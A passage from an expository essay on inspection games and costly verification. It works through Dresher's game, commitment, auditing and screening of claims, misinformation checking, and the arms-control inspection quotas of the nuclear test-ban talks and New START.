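Take 12 periods, one intended violation worth 1 and a penalty of 1.

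| Inspections | Value to the inspector | Chance of inspecting in the first period | Gain from one more inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 3 | −0.55 | 22% | 0.14 |
| 6 | −0.18 | 41% | 0.08 |
| 9 | −0.01 | 49% | 0.01 |

An inspector bargaining over a quota would need to know the figures in the last column. Each of the first few inspections is worth about a seventh of the damage from a violation, and the tenth is worth almost nothing.

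With three inspections, *s*(12, 3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 and *s*(11, 2) = 1 + 11 + 55 = 67, so she inspects in the first period with probability 67/299. If he violates in that period, her expected payoff is 67/299 − 232/299 = −165/299, or about −0.55. If he obeys, the game continues with 11 periods and either two or three inspections left, and her expected payoff is also −165/299. She then inspects in the second period with probability 16% if she inspected in the first and 24% if she didn't. He violates in the first period only about 7% of the time.

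An inspector with three inspections to use over 12 periods should inspect in the first period with a probability slightly below the 25% that an even spread would give. The effect is easiest to see with a single inspection, which should fall in each of the first eleven periods with probability 1/13, rather than 1/12, and in the last with probability 2/13.

Holding back an inspection isn't always right. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a polluter who has a truckload of toxic waste to dispose of on each of 20 days. Legal disposal costs him 0.5 a load. Dumping a load in the river is free unless the inspector is watching that day, in which case it costs him 1 and the game continues. An inspector who can watch on only one day should toss a coin every morning, starting with the first, and inspect when it lands heads. The threat of inspection costs him 0.5 a day and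 lasts two days on average, so it costs him about 1 in all. If she held the inspection for longer, he would dump every load and pay the same 1 when she finally came. The polluter gains nothing by waiting because he faces a new decision every day, unlike Dresher's violator, who has one violation to commit and can wait for the inspector to run out of inspections.

### Violations that nobody saw

The recursion seems to assume that the inspector knows which cell of the bottom row she is in after a period without an inspection, but she has no way to tell whether a violation has just taken place.

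With one intended violation, it doesn't matter whether she knows if he has already violated. If he has already succeeded, nothing she does from then on changes the result, so she may as well act as though the violation is still to come. More surprisingly, the same is true for any number of violations. The formula for her inspection probability contains *n*, *m* and *b*, but neither *k*, the number of intended violations, nor any of the rewards. With three inspections in 12 periods, the value falls from −0.55 for one intended violation to −1.66 against an opponent who violates as often as he dares, yet her probability of inspecting in the first period is still 67/299. Von Stengel says he has no intuitive explanation for this beyond the algebra.

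There is a proof that the inspector can choose her best strategy without knowing about past violations exactly when the penalty is proportional to the reward the violator was after. A thief might steal nuclear material a little at a time, with the final theft, which completes a bomb, worth far more to him than the others. With two periods and one inspection left, the inspector's best probability of inspecting in the first of the two periods is 1 / (2 + penalty/reward). If the penalty is 1, that is 1/3 for a theft worth 1 and about 48% for a final theft worth 10, so she needs to know how much he has already taken.

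### Commitment over many periods

So far the inspector has gained whatever a caught violator lost. Michael Maschler, who took up Dresher's game in 1966, thought this wrong for arms control, because discovering a violation means that the treaty has failed, and both sides would prefer that there had been no violation. Suppose the inspector loses 1 if she misses a violation and 0.5 if she catches it. With three inspections in 12 periods and no commitment, her expected loss is 0.87. The one-shot paradox also holds here, since von Stengel's formulas show that tripling the violator's penalty leaves her expected loss unchanged and only leads her to inspect later.

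In Maschler's leadership version of the game, the inspector announces the probability that she will inspect in each period, then lets a random device decide whether she does. The probabilities are the same as before and leave the violator indifferent between obeying and violating, but he now obeys as long as she has inspections left. Maschler assumed that an indifferent violator would choose what suits the inspector. This assumption is harmless because she can make him strictly prefer obeying by raising the probabilities slightly.

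The inspector's expected loss is now 0.55, entirely because there is a 55% chance that she runs out of inspections before the end and her opponent then violates freely. Commitment therefore postpones the violation in those cases and prevents it in the other 45%. Tripling the penalty does reduce a committed inspector's loss, to 0.30.

The violator can't make the same kind of announcement as the inspector because, as von Stengel points out, someone with a duty to obey the law can hardly announce a probability of breaking it.

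### Where the assumptions give way

These results depend on the inspector choosing her visits at random. If she avoids visiting two months in a row, the violator can wait for a visit and then violate safely the next month. Scheduling all three visits on fixed dates is worse, because anyone who learns the dates can violate on another day with no risk. People are poor at producing random sequences in their heads, so she should use a die or a random number generator and keep the draws secret until she acts on them.

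Visits are worth more to the inspector when the violator can't see them, because he can't count them to learn when her budget is gone. If she hides three random visits among 12 periods, he has a one-in-four chance of getting caught whenever he violates, and his expected gain is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, compared with 0.55 when he can see the visits. With six visits, hiding them lowers his expected gain from 0.18 to zero.

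Hiding the size of the budget has a less predictable effect. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has working capacity, and learns about it from whether audits occur. Under the earlier one-shot payoffs, a 10% chance of a check is enough to deter. Suppose that a working inspector checks 15% of the time and that the firm sees a 20% chance that its inspector can't check at all. At first, the firm expects a check with probability 12%, and it obeys. After five periods without a check, its estimate has dropped to 9.6% and it has reason to stop obeying, even though a working inspector may have skipped those periods by chance.

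Imperfect detection raises both the checking rate and the violation rate. If a check detects a violation only half the time, the one-shot checker has to check 20% of the time to leave the violator indifferent, and without commitment, violations rise to 10%. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest party who may be punished anyway has less to gain from honesty. If one in ten checks on an honest party produces a false alarm, the required checking rate rises from 10% to 11%. In Dresher's game with three inspections, checks that miss half of the violations increase the inspector's expected loss from 0.55 to 0.75. If they miss more than half, the violator can profit from a violation even when he knows the inspector will check in that period. *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* also lets the violator choose how much to cheat. More cheating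 brings a larger gain but a greater risk that an inspection will expose it.

Perhaps the most dangerous assumption is that the checker knows the violator's payoffs. Suppose she commits to a checking rate of 10.1% because she believes he stands to gain 10, when he actually stands to gain 12. Deterring him takes a rate of 11.8%, so he breaks the rule every time, and her average loss rises from 0.5 to about 90. A margin of safety would add little to her loss, since committing to a rate of 15% would deter him at an average loss of only 0.75.

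She also needs to allow for the chance that he underestimates how often she checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), on auditing people who game a scoring system, notes that agents respond to a committed rate if they can observe it, and otherwise to the rate they imagine, which may be lower. If thieves think a firm calls half as often as it does, the firm has to call twice as often to have the same effect, or find some way to show them its records.

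### When the checker can't bind herself

Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, separates two promises a checker might make, one about how she will inspect and one about what she will do afterwards. In his model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm, and only the firm knows how cleanly it can operate. The firm reports its technology, the regulator may pay to inspect it, and the firm can refuse any limit by shutting down.

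A regulator who can make both promises leaves the cleanest firms alone, inspects those in the middle at random and shuts out the dirtiest. A firm in the middle gets a laxer limit than it needs, and an even laxer one if an inspection confirms its report. This reward gives firms a reason to report honestly even when inspections are rare.

Without commitment, the regulator cannot credibly promise the reward, because once she has seen the firm's true technology, she has no reason to let it pollute more than necessary. Random inspection also loses its advantage. She will randomize only if she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and in that case she could always inspect at no loss and give firms less reason to lie. Equilibria with random inspection still exist, but none is better for her than the best equilibrium in which each report leads either to a certain inspection or to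 none. Ahmadzadeh shows that she is strictly worse off than with full commitment whenever the best policy without randomness inspects a positive share of firms.

This result doesn't apply directly to Dresher's game because the violator there sends no report. In that game, an inspector without commitment still has to randomize, but she loses the violator's obedience, which accounts for the difference between 0.87 and 0.55.

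A promise to inspect with a given probability is also unusually hard to enforce. A court can establish whether an inspection took place, but not whether it had a 10% chance of taking place. Ahmadzadeh gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can bind itself to emission standards in law but can't credibly promise to audit a fixed share of firms, because it depends on Congress for its budget every year. Von Stengel suggests one remedy for treaties, a public randomizing device that both sides can watch.

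Another is to make skipping a check unattractive. In Ahmadzadeh's model, a regulator can commit to limits but not to inspections. She announces that if she fails to inspect a firm when an inspection is due, the firm will face a limit so strict that it will shut down. Skipping the inspection would then leave her with nothing, so she inspects, and she does as well as she would under the best policy without randomness. The clerk's firm could get a similar effect from a payment system that refuses any new bank account without a recorded phone call.

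Fixed schedules can also work. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, study a firm that must stay in compliance and report any breach. When the inspector cannot commit to a plan in advance, its best equilibrium uses regular, predictable inspections, which stop while the firm is reporting a breach and paying fines. Predictability is less of a problem there than in Dresher's game because the firm's compliance status tends to persist, so a later inspection can still find a breach that began earlier.

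A checker can also hand the job to a supervisor who is paid separately. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that this can restore commitment, since the supervisor has no reason to save the checker's money. It also makes collusion possible, because a violator who stands to gain 10 can offer the supervisor a share.

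## Choosing which of many claims to check

An inspector facing a single opponent has to decide when to check, but an accounts department with 1,000 bills to pay also has to decide which invoices to check. Suppose it has the staff to check 100 of them, and that a check always exposes a false invoice. The obvious policy is to pick the 100 at random.

### Random samples

If *d* of *N* claims are false and the checker picks *s* claims at random, her chance of finding at least one false claim is

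1 − C(*N* − *d*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*).

| False claims among 1,000 | Chance that 100 random checks find one or more | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |

A sample of this size measures average quality well. If all 100 invoices turn out to be genuine, the department can be 95% confident that no more than 28 of the 1,000 are false. That may be enough for clerical errors that cost a few dollars each. But the sample offers little protection against a thief who needs to succeed only once, because a single false invoice has a 90% chance of escaping it. If it does, the department will conclude, correctly, that nearly all its invoices are genuine. The thief is also better off sending one false invoice for $200,000 than a hundred for $2,000 each, because the department is almost certain to check at least one of the hundred.

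The checking rate should therefore depend on what a thief could gain from each claim. Suppose ten of the invoices are for $200,000 and the other 990 are for $2,000, and a thief who gets caught loses $50,000. The department can deter him by checking just over 80% of the large invoices and just under 4% of the small ones, according to the inspection game formula, gain / (gain + cost of getting caught). That takes about 46 checks. Checking both sizes at a 10% rate takes 100 checks and still leaves a thief with an average gain of $175,000 from forging a large invoice.

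### Rivals for one prize

Most people who send invoices are honest, but people competing for something all have a reason to exaggerate. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a decision-maker who has one thing to give away, such as a research grant or a new hospital, and can't charge for it. Each applicant knows how much good it would do if they received it. The decision-maker can find out only by paying for a check.

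In one example, two applicants, A and B, are each worth between 0 and 100 to the agency, with all values equally likely. A check costs 8 and reveals the true value. An applicant caught lying loses the grant but faces no other penalty.

| Rule | How often the agency makes a check | Average value after checking costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Never | 50.0 |
| Check the higher claim | Always | 58.7 |
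| Give A the grant unchecked if B claims less than 8, otherwise check the higher claim | 92% | 59.3 |
| The same rule, with 40 in place of 8 | 60% | 60.8 |

Without checks, both applicants would claim 100 and the agency would learn nothing. If the agency always checks the higher claim, lying is useless, but it sometimes pays 8 to check a claim of less than 8. It can save that money by giving the grant to A whenever both claims are below 8. A then gets the grant whenever B's claim is below 8, whatever A claims, so the agency doesn't need to check A in those cases either.

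The best cutoff is much higher than 8. If B claims *x*, the agency can give A the grant unchecked, which is worth 50 on average, or it can check the higher claim. The higher of A's value and *x* averages 50 + *x*²/200, and the check costs 8. The two options are equally good when *x*²/200 = 8, so *x* = 40. For other distributions, the cutoff *t*\* solves

∫ *F*(*τ*) d*τ* = *c*, with the integral running from A's lowest possible value to *t*\*,

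where *F*(*τ*) is the probability that A's value is at most *τ* and *c* is the cost of a check.

Neither applicant can gain by lying. If B is worth 30 but claims 90, B can win only if that claim is the higher one, and then the agency checks it. If B's claim is below 40, A gets the grant whatever A claims. If B's claim is above 40, A can also win only with a claim that the agency will check. This holds even if each applicant knows what the other has claimed, so the agency doesn't need to keep claims secret or randomize its checks, though it must commit to following its rule.

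Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a favored-agent mechanism and prove that no other rule does better, though the agency may choose at random between equally good versions of it. The agency should favor applicants who are expensive to check, likely to be valuable, or predictable. If checking A cost 18 instead of 8, the agency should still favor A, and B's claim would have to exceed 50 to trigger a check. A favored applicant can still be unlikely to win. In one of their examples, the favored applicant gets the prize slightly more than 1% of the time, because the rival almost always clears the cutoff.

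The rule allows some bad decisions because preventing them would take more checking than it is worth. For example, if A is worth 5 and B is worth 39, A gets the grant.

### A fixed number of checks

An agency with a fixed team of experts can check only a limited number of claims, even when more seem worth checking. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) finds the best rule for allocating several identical items, such as work permits, when there are fewer checks than items.

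Giving the permits to the highest claimants would fail because some winners would go unchecked, so an applicant with no merit would have nothing to lose by lying. The agency has to give weak applicants something to lose, so it holds a lottery for any permits left after rewarding merit.

Suppose three applicants, again worth 0 to 100 each, want two permits, and the agency can make one check. The best rule has two cutoffs, at about 35 and 45. An applicant who claims more than 45 gets a permit if the claim is one of the two highest. One who claims between 35 and 45 gets a permit only if the claim is the highest. The agency picks one of these winners at random and checks the claim, and a winner caught lying gets nothing. Any remaining permits go to the other applicants by lottery.

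If the claims are 80, 60 and 20, the first two applicants win on merit and the agency checks one of them. If the claims are 80, 40 and 20, only the first wins on merit, and the other two enter a lottery for the second permit. If all three claims are below 35, the agency awards both permits by lottery and doesn't use its check.

Under the better rule, the two permits produce an average total value of 122.3. A pure lottery would produce 100, and perfect knowledge of all three applicants would produce 125, so one check provides nearly 90% of the benefit of perfect knowledge. A simpler rule, which checks the highest claim and draws lots for the second permit, produces 112.5. It deters lying more than it needs to, and the better rule gives up some of that excess deterrence to award the second permit on merit more often.

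An honest applicant worth less than 35 has about a 35% chance of a permit, the same as if they lied. But the two chances are equal only on average. An applicant who learned that both rivals had claimed more than 45 would know there would be no lottery, and could only gain by lying. The agency therefore has to keep the claims secret until everyone has applied, and applicants who share information can beat the rule. The favored-agent mechanism doesn't have this weakness.

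When the agency can divide what it gives out, it can also discourage lies by giving people less than they ask for. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, use the example of a regulator that gives carbon permits to firms. A firm that asks for no more than a basic amount gets it without a check. Firms that ask for more enter a pool for random checks. Those that pass get everything they asked for, those caught lying get nothing, and unchecked firms get less than they asked for, so an honest firm in the pool is better off if it is checked.

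Sometimes the agency can take back only part of the prize after it catches a lie. For this case, with one prize and many claimants, *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) finds that the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks a winner from the list at random. The random draw reduces the gain from lying, because even the highest claim earns only a chance at the prize.

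### When everyone lies at once

In these contests, a lie can succeed only if a rival loses. Applicants for a public benefit don't usually compete this way, since any number of them can receive the highest payment. But the agency can check only a limited number of claims, so each additional liar makes lying safer for the rest.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, calculate how large a budget has to be to prevent this. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit that pays $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000 depending on need. Of these, 700 qualify for the lowest payment, 200 for the middle one and 100 for the highest. Anyone caught lying loses the payment and pays a $2,000 fine.

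If everyone else is honest, the agency needs few checks. Suppose it checks 25% of the claims for $2,000 and 40% of those for $3,000. Someone who qualifies for $1,000 would then get $1,000 on average from either lie, the same as from an honest claim. Slightly higher rates make honesty strictly better. That takes about 90 checks, 50 on claims for $2,000 and 40 on claims for $3,000.

Now suppose that all 1,000 people claim $3,000. The same 90 checks cover only 9% of the claims, and a liar can expect $3,000 − 0.09 × $5,000 = $2,550. Even the people who qualify for $2,000 would rather lie. In general, everyone claiming the highest payment is an equilibrium, however the agency distributes its checks, if the budget is no larger than

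number of claimants × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for falsely claiming the highest.

Here the penalty is the $3,000 payment plus the fine, so the threshold is 1,000 × $1,000 / $5,000 = 200 checks. With 200 checks, each claim has a 20% chance of being checked, so the expected penalty for lying is $1,000, which equals what someone in the middle group gains by lying. People in the lowest group gain more, so they lie too.

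With a budget between 90 and 200 checks, either universal honesty or universal lying can persist, depending on what applicants expect one another to do. Das and colleagues prove that with more than 200 checks, the agency can rule out universal lying by committing to a plan that depends on the claims it receives. If the claims match the true mix of needs, it checks at the normal rates. If too many people claim the highest payment, it uses all its checks on those claims.

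The agency therefore needs the capacity for more than 200 checks, although it will make only about 90 when the plan works. A manager who saw 110 unused checks every year might cut them as waste, leaving the agency with no defense if applicants began to lie together. The plan also requires the agency to know the true mix of needs beforehand. The proof shows only that universal lying is no longer stable, not how long a population of liars would take to become honest.

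For any fixed set of checking rates, the people who lie are those entitled to the least, because the best lie pays everyone the same on average, while honesty pays more to people who qualify for more. An agency may do best to tolerate some lying. Das and colleagues show that if nearly everyone qualifies for the highest payment, paying it to all who claim it can be cheaper than making enough checks to keep the rest honest.

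### A self-graded exam

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026), students take an exam at home and report their own scores, and the teacher can call some of them in to retake it under supervision. The paper sets a stricter goal, which is that honesty must be every student's best choice whatever the others do, and no honest student may get less than they deserve.

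The solution is to guarantee everyone a minimum grade *γ*. A student who reports a score *t* above *γ* faces a retake with probability

(*t* − *γ*) / (*t* + *ξ*),

where −*ξ* is the lowest grade that the teacher may give a cheat. Suppose the minimum is 60 and a cheat gets zero. The teacher then checks 25% of the students who report 80 and 40% of those who report 100. A cheat who reports 80 gets an average of 0.75 × 80 = 60, and one who reports 100 gets an average of 0.6 × 100 = 60. Every lie is worth 60 on average, which any student can have without lying.

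The drawback is that students who deserve less than 60 get 60 anyway. A lower minimum inflates grades less but requires more checks. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule meeting their conditions offers a better trade-off. On the actual distribution of scores from the SAT, an American college admissions test, checking 20% of students keeps the average inflation below 5% of the grade. The researchers also apply the rule to American incomes by tax bracket, treating a lower tax rate as a higher grade. If the government takes the whole income of anyone caught cheating, it can tax everyone correctly by checking 30% of them. If it caps the top tax rate at 25%, it needs to check only 14.6%.

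Since each student's chance of being checked depends only on their own report, lying doesn't become safer when others do it. But the number of checks is no longer capped. If 1,000 students all report 100, the teacher has to check about 400 of them. If her budget doesn't allow that many, she can't check each student with the promised probability, and lying again becomes safer when everyone does it.

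The results also rely on perfect checks. An honest student who has a bad day at the retake would look like a cheat, so the teacher can't give a zero for every mismatch. Meir and colleagues' simplest mechanism for noisy checks gives unchecked students 25 points more than they report and bases checked students' grades on the retake. If all scores from 0 to 100 are equally common, it checks half the students and inflates grades by about 8 points on average, and the lowest possible grade is −75. With perfect checks and the same lowest grade, the teacher could keep average inflation at that level by checking only about 11% of students.

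### Screening before verification

Honest claimants make the checker's work easier, but she can also use an easy-to-compute score to choose which claims to check. The clerk might rank 1,000 emails by how suspicious they look, then call about the top 100. Because the number of checks is fixed, whether a claim gets checked depends on how the other claims score, whereas a two-threshold policy uses the score to decide how to treat each claim separately.

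You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much a score can help. Let *K* be the number of claims screened, *B* the number verified and *p* the share of all claims that are worth verifying. Let *J* be the information that the score carries about whether a claim is worth verifying, measured in bits. A useless score has a *J* of zero. The average number of useful checks is then at most

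*Bp* + 0.59 √(*JKB*).

The first term is what the checker would get by choosing at random, and the second is the most that screening can add.

Suppose that 100 of the clerk's 1,000 emails are fraudulent, that a check is useful if it exposes a fraud, and that the score carries only 0.01 bits of information. A hundred random calls would expose 10 frauds on average. Using the score to choose the calls raises that average to at most about 29. If the clerk screens 4,000 emails with the same share of frauds and still makes 100 calls, the limit rises to 47. Because of the square root, the clerk has to quadruple either the pool or the information in the score to double what screening adds. Quadrupling the number of calls also only doubles what screening adds, but it quadruples the number of frauds that random calls would expose.

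Ranking the claims and verifying the top *B* gives the same square-root growth when the score is weak, but usually a smaller gain than the limit allows. If the scores follow a bell curve, You's formula gives about 16 frauds rather than 29. The benefit of a larger pool also fades quickly. For a fixed number of checks, screening 100 claims per check instead of 10 increases the contribution of screening by about half, and screening 1,000 instead of 100 adds only another quarter. The gains last longer if a few claims have extreme scores, because the checker acts only on the top of the ranking. The number of frauds a score places at the very top is therefore a better test of it than how well it ranks claims on average.

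This assumes that nobody games the score. The theorems in You apply only to settings without an adversary, and the paper warns that adversaries can give false claims the features of true ones. If the clerk calls only about the top 100, a thief whose email looks harmless has no chance of facing a call, compared with a 10% chance under random sampling.

Reserving some calls for random checks gives every email a chance of being checked, but leaves fewer calls for the highest-scoring ones. If the clerk spends 80 calls on the top scorers and 20 on a random selection of the other 920 emails, a thief with a harmless-looking email faces a call 2.2% of the time. To deter him, the penalty for getting caught would have to be 45 times his gain, compared with nine times if all 100 calls were random. Screening catches more careless thieves but gives careful ones a better chance of escaping, so the right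 split depends on how many thieves know how emails are scored and how much they can steal.

### How checking changes the supply of falsehoods

The share of false claims also depends on how much people check. Cisternas and Vásquez (2022), in *Misinformation in Social Media*, model a platform on which producers invent news stories to attract views. A user who sees a story can pay to check it before deciding whether to share it. Users like sharing stories only if they are true, so false stories spread only through users who share without checking.

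For someone who would otherwise share a story unchecked, a check is worth the chance that the story is false times the loss from sharing a falsehood. Suppose that the effort of a check equals a loss of 1 and that 30% of new stories are false. If nobody checks, 30% of the stories in circulation are false, and anyone who would lose less than 3.3 by sharing a falsehood does better to share without checking. Suppose instead that half the users check before sharing and the rest share everything. The checkers pass on only true stories, so the proportion of false stories in circulation falls to 24%, and anyone who would lose less than 4.1 does better to skip the check. As more people check, a smaller proportion of stories are false, so more people share without checking, which makes inventing news more profitable.

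This resembles the inspection game, in which a drop in violations leads the inspector to inspect less. But Cisternas and Vásquez also find that a drop in falsehoods can lead to more checking. When falsehoods are very common, some users share nothing, because checking isn't worth the effort if most stories turn out to be false. As falsehoods become less common, these users start sharing again, and some of them check. When producers invent a moderate amount of news, this effect can outweigh the first, and the same platform can settle into either a lot of checking or none.

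Where both outcomes are possible, the one with a lot of checking has more invented stories. Users are still better off, because true stories circulate so much more that falsehoods make up a smaller share of what they see. A platform that judged its policies by the number of false stories produced would therefore choose the wrong outcome. Falsehoods can also have a good side effect in Merlino and Tabasso's model in *Optimal verification of (mis)information in networks*, where someone who checks a false message learns the truth, so more misinformation can lead more people to know it.

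The same feedback complicates attempts to help users. When many users already check, making checks easier leads to more checking and a smaller proportion of false stories. An automatic filter that removes some false stories also lowers that proportion, but the false stories that get past it spread further because users have become more trusting. Labeling stories that users have confirmed as true leaves a larger proportion of false stories among the unlabeled ones, which people then share less. Cisternas and Vásquez also conclude that users who check usually check too little for the common good, since each does all the work of a check while everyone who sees the news later benefits.

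## Which checks and interventions are allowed

A checker may lack the budget for a check, or the other side or the law may forbid it, as with the clerk and the supplier's mailbox. Even when a check is within her budget and permitted, she may skip it because it would harm someone or reveal something useful to the adversary.

American, British and Soviet negotiators faced all of these limits between 1958 and 1963, when they tried to ban nuclear tests. They argued mostly about how many inspections the treaty should permit.

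### From 100 inspections to seven

Other countries can detect the fallout from an atmospheric nuclear test without inspecting the site. An underground test is harder to prove because it can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, show from declassified American documents that the experts didn't settle how to decide whether a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors.

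The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over inspections. In May 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that the treaty fix the number of inspections instead, so that nobody would have to vote on each one. He thought that "no large number" would be necessary, because the possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". This is the logic of the inspection game. The two sides spent the next four years disagreeing about how many inspections to allow each year.

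American officials started with much higher figures. In June 1959 they discussed a "budget of 100 inspections per year", and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission thought even that was too low. A month later, President Eisenhower's science adviser told him that about 1,715 tremors a year in the Soviet Union were as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. Unless inspectors visited all of them, he said, they had a negligible chance of catching a series of small tests.

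The negotiators therefore considered a treaty that would exempt small underground tests. The Americans decided to ask for inspections of 20% of the unidentified tremors above the threshold, or about 20 a year. Cost was also a problem. In May 1960, an Air Force official startled his colleagues by estimating that 22 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion.

| Date | Inspections a year sought by the US and Britain | Inspections a year offered by the Soviet Union |
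|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Drop the demand and allow underground tests | 0 |

The Western figure fell partly because the Americans had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the estimate, but the Air Force office that produced it worked in secrecy, and the Americans had forgone an outside review to protect their intelligence methods. As a result, nobody found the error for several years, and the Americans negotiated from a wrong number in the meantime.

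To see what the quotas could do, suppose that 100 suspicious tremors occur each year, as the 1960 proposal implied, and that inspectors choose among them at random and always recognize a test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of five tests | Penalty needed to deter a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 4 times the gain |
| 7 | 7% | 31% | 13 times the gain |
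| 3 | 3% | 14% | 32 times the gain |

Inspectors with good intelligence could do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The number of tremors matters as much as the quota. If better seismology left only 35 tremors unexplained, seven inspections would again cover 20% of them.

### Why neither side moved

The Americans did not believe that instruments alone could distinguish every test from an earthquake, and they also had to satisfy the Senate. James Goodby, who worked on the American proposals, recalls in interviews published by ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy, that the Senate seemed unlikely to ratify a treaty with three inspections but might have accepted five. In January 1963, President Kennedy authorized his negotiator to settle for five.

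Khrushchev's main objection was spying. According to Time magazine's chronology of the talks, the Soviets complained in 1961 that the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies". The fear had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the country. Khrushchev also had a weakness to hide, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspectors could have learned this on their first trip if they visited a base that revealed it, so cutting the quota from seven to five did little to protect the secret.

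A misunderstanding made it harder for Khrushchev to compromise. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials believed after two conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas with few earthquakes. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, but the Americans then asked for more.

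The two sides also hadn't agreed on what an inspection would consist of. Goodby says the Americans offered to discuss the number of inspections once they knew what inspectors would be able to do, but the Soviet side refused to tell them. Nobody could tell how far apart the two sides were without knowing this. For example, seven visits that each had a 40% chance of recognizing a test would catch fewer tests on average than three visits that always recognized one.

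### Wiesner's formula

In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed in 1963 to accept Khrushchev's three inspections a year for the whole Soviet Union and add two that the Americans could use only in the Kurile Islands. The Kuriles had 38% of Soviet earthquakes and Kamchatka had 35%, and both were small, remote areas containing little that the Soviet Union needed to hide. In another version of the proposal, the Americans would get three extra inspections to use in either the Kuriles or southern Kamchatka.

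Wiesner said that the first version would deter secret tests about as well as five unrestricted inspections, and the arithmetic is consistent with that. Suppose again that 38 of 100 suspicious tremors are in the Kuriles. Five unrestricted inspections would cover 5% of all tremors. Under Wiesner's plan, the two island inspections would cover 5.3% of the Kurile tremors, and the other three would cover 4.8% of the remaining 62. The Soviet Union would face about the same chance of inspection wherever it tested, and no more foreigners would visit the rest of the country than Khrushchev had already offered to admit. More island inspections would add little deterrence, because a violator would test somewhere else.

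Wiesner also proposed replacing the yearly quotas with five-year totals of 15 inspections for the whole country and 10 for the Kuriles. Under a yearly quota of five, a violator who has seen the fifth inspection can test without risking another until January. A five-year total lets the inspectors make extra visits in a suspicious year and save them in a quiet one. The Soviet Union would receive the same number of visits on average, but they might come in bunches.

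Soviet negotiators could object that the Americans might use all their inspections in the first year and then break the treaty. Wiesner answered this objection with annual limits of four general inspections and three Kurile inspections. These limits restrict how much inspectors can see in a short time, but they also weaken deterrence, because a violator would be safe for the rest of any year in which the inspectors reached both limits. Inspectors who reached both limits every year would have no inspections left for the fifth year, so they would still have to ration their visits, as in Dresher's game.

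The combined ceiling was seven, the number the Americans had been demanding. Kennedy could have told the Senate he had won up to seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev could have told his colleagues he had held the average to three outside the Kuriles.

Wiesner was also willing to compromise on the automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that both sides wanted to install. The Americans had asked for seven and the Soviet Union had offered three. He thought the stations added so little that the Americans could accept three or do without them. If the other side dislikes a check that adds little, offering to drop it is a concession that sacrifices little verification.

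### A treaty that needed no inspectors

Wiesner's plan could work only if Khrushchev still wanted a complete ban, and by July he had stopped offering any inspections. In a report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American envoy Averell Harriman said that Khrushchev had withdrawn the two or three he had proposed. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, Khrushchev compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon.

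The negotiators then agreed within ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. They had narrowed the ban to tests that each country could already monitor from outside the others' territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but underground testing continued for another three decades.

The failure to agree on a complete ban had a downside, just as abstaining does for the clerk. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought a complete ban, even with imperfect verification, would be less risky for the United States than no ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed because they wanted to keep testing and expected the Soviet Union to cheat. More inspections would have addressed only their concern about cheating.

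Even under the limited test ban treaty, both sides had reasons not to press every suspicion. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, and the National Security Archive (2013) reports that the two superpowers avoided publicly criticizing each other over these possible breaches.

### New START's inspections

Later treaties permitted more inspections. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the two countries carried out 18 visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The negotiators had settled the kind of detail that Soviet officials refused to discuss in 1963, agreeing that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape".

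New START's inspectors had an easier task than inspectors looking for a secret explosion, because each side told the other how many weapons it had and where they were. In one type of inspection, described in the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design but had to leave their number visible. New START restricted what inspectors could see, whereas Wiesner had tried to protect Soviet secrets by restricting where they could go.

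A small quota of inspections can work well against large-scale cheating. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Suppose one side put extra warheads on 70 of them, and 18 inspections each counted the warheads on one weapon chosen at random. The inspections would have an 85% chance of finding at least one violation. They would probably miss a single overloaded missile, but that would matter much less than a single successful nuclear test might.

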